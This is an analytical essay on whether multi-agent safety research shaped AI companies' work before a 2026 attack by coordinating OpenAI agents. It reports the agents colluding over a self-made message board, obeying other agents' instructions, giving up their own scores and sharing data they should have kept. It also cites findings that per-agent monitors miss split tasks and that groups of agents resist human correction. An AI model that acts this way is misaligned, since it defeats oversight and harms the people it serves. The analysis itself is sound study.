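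The DeepMind papers from 2025 were right that a group could become more dangerous than its members. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability, even one that ran for a very long time, would probably have missed some of the group's milestones. But the papers' proposals were for markets, and the agents on the message board helped each other for free. Most of them were copies of one model inside one company. Signatures and trusted identities, which would make an agent market safer, helped this group coordinate an attack.

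The episode surprised even people who study AI risk professionally. One of the three investigators said so in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and called the episode a major warning. A researcher who had read every general warning about swarms might still not have guessed that one would form during a test, among agents trying to impress a grader.

In 2021, Melting Pot found that agents' performance with familiar partners is a poor guide to how they will behave with unfamiliar ones. Of the earlier findings, this was probably the closest to what went wrong. OpenAI had trained its models to work with teammates on the same task, through an official messaging tool. In July, they met unfamiliar agents that had different tasks, and used a message board they had made themselves. OpenAI's technical report on the attack acknowledges that these conditions differed from those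 in training.

### Did the companies use the research?

*Distributional AGI Safety* helped inspire Google DeepMind's fund for multi-agent safety, which is the clearest link between research and a company's spending. But the fund pays for future work and came too late to affect events in July.

The companies were doing little testing of groups of agents. Anderson reviewed the system cards that developers publish with new models and found in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in them, apart from some basic tests of ability for Opus 5. The Arena seems to have been useful, because it exposed behaviour that Anthropic could trace to particular training, and Anthropic changed that training. But credit for the test goes to Andon Labs, not to any laboratory's game theorists.

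Anthropic's own experiments clearly draw on game theory, but the prisoner's dilemma and the Bertrand game are standard textbook examples. The company also points out that people rely on reputations, courts and markets to decide whom to trust, and that AI agents have nothing equivalent. Dafoe and colleagues made a similar case for institutions in 2020, drawing on a long tradition in economics and political science. The resemblance doesn't show which of these sources, if any, influenced Anthropic.

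After the attack, OpenAI announced changes that multi-agent researchers would recognise. It is creating training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and expanding its evaluations of how agents interact. It is also making wider use of training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and it now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning in training and tests where they can use tools. OpenAI presents these changes as lessons from its own investigation, and the part of its technical report about communication between agents mentions no outside research.

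By late August 2026, there was good evidence that companies had begun to work on multi-agent safety, and much less evidence that they had relied on earlier research to do it. A company can use an idea without citing it, and many of the methods OpenAI is now applying more broadly were in development well before the attack. But if the research had done much to shape OpenAI's tests before July, the company would probably have understood sooner what the messages its staff noticed in May could lead to.

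### Was the research neglected, or was the training dangerous?

The incidents can support a case for more of this research. People had warned about groups of agents, companies had mostly tested agents one at a time, and a group then did serious harm. Cooperative AI researchers have also shown why better monitoring of single agents may not be enough. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitors that watched each agent separately failed to catch a harmful task split among several agents. He also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be willing to accept human correction and still resist it as a group.

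This argument is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and OpenAI believes its existing monitors would have detected it. The research looks more valuable for attacks that are better hidden. Some of its findings are also less alarming. A 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit.

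Others will see the attack as a consequence of multi-agent training. OpenAI trains its most advanced models to divide a job among "subagents", which can exchange information through an official tool. According to its technical report, agents without the tool occasionally found other ways to communicate during training, and training then reinforced the habit. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should have kept to themselves, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when models generalised from their training with the tool.

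Anderson also reports that OpenAI thinks subagent training played an important part in making its agents defer to one another. In its published account, the company says more cautiously that the agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by others. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration could explain why agents treated messages as instructions, but their investigation did not cover the behaviour's origins in training. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it is more credible because it reflects badly on the company's own methods. A stronger test would compare the model with one trained in the same way but without subagents.

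People also disagree about which part of the training would be to blame. If OpenAI rewarded agents for the success of their whole team, the agents might have learned to give up their own scores to help it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* argues that team rewards may not be necessary for this behavior, because an agent that has learned to follow instructions it finds in its surroundings might give up its own score when another agent tells it to. The commenter admits not knowing how OpenAI trains its models.

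In either case, subagent training has a commercial purpose that doesn't depend on game theory. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a paid service in which a main agent can start a tree of subagents, wait for their results and combine them. Anthropic has also found that teamwork can be useful. When 45 of its agents searched for security flaws together, they found flaws at about the same cost as agents working separately, but most were flaws the separate agents hadn't found. The company expects specialised teams to outperform uncoordinated search in future.

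A subagent is also meant to share the main agent's goal, so training one involves few of the conflicts of interest that make game theory difficult. Nothing in the published accounts connects this training to DeepMind's work on social dilemmas or Meta's work on Diplomacy. The most likely connection is through Noam Brown's multi-agent team at OpenAI, since Brown has said the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents. But OpenAI has not said which team designed the training that it thinks contributed to the attack.

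The two readings are therefore compatible, because they mostly concern different people's work. There is fairly good evidence that multi-agent training contributed to the attack, but only weak evidence that game-theory research did. OpenAI trained its models to cooperate because cooperation was useful, and the attack showed that they had not learned well enough whom to refuse.
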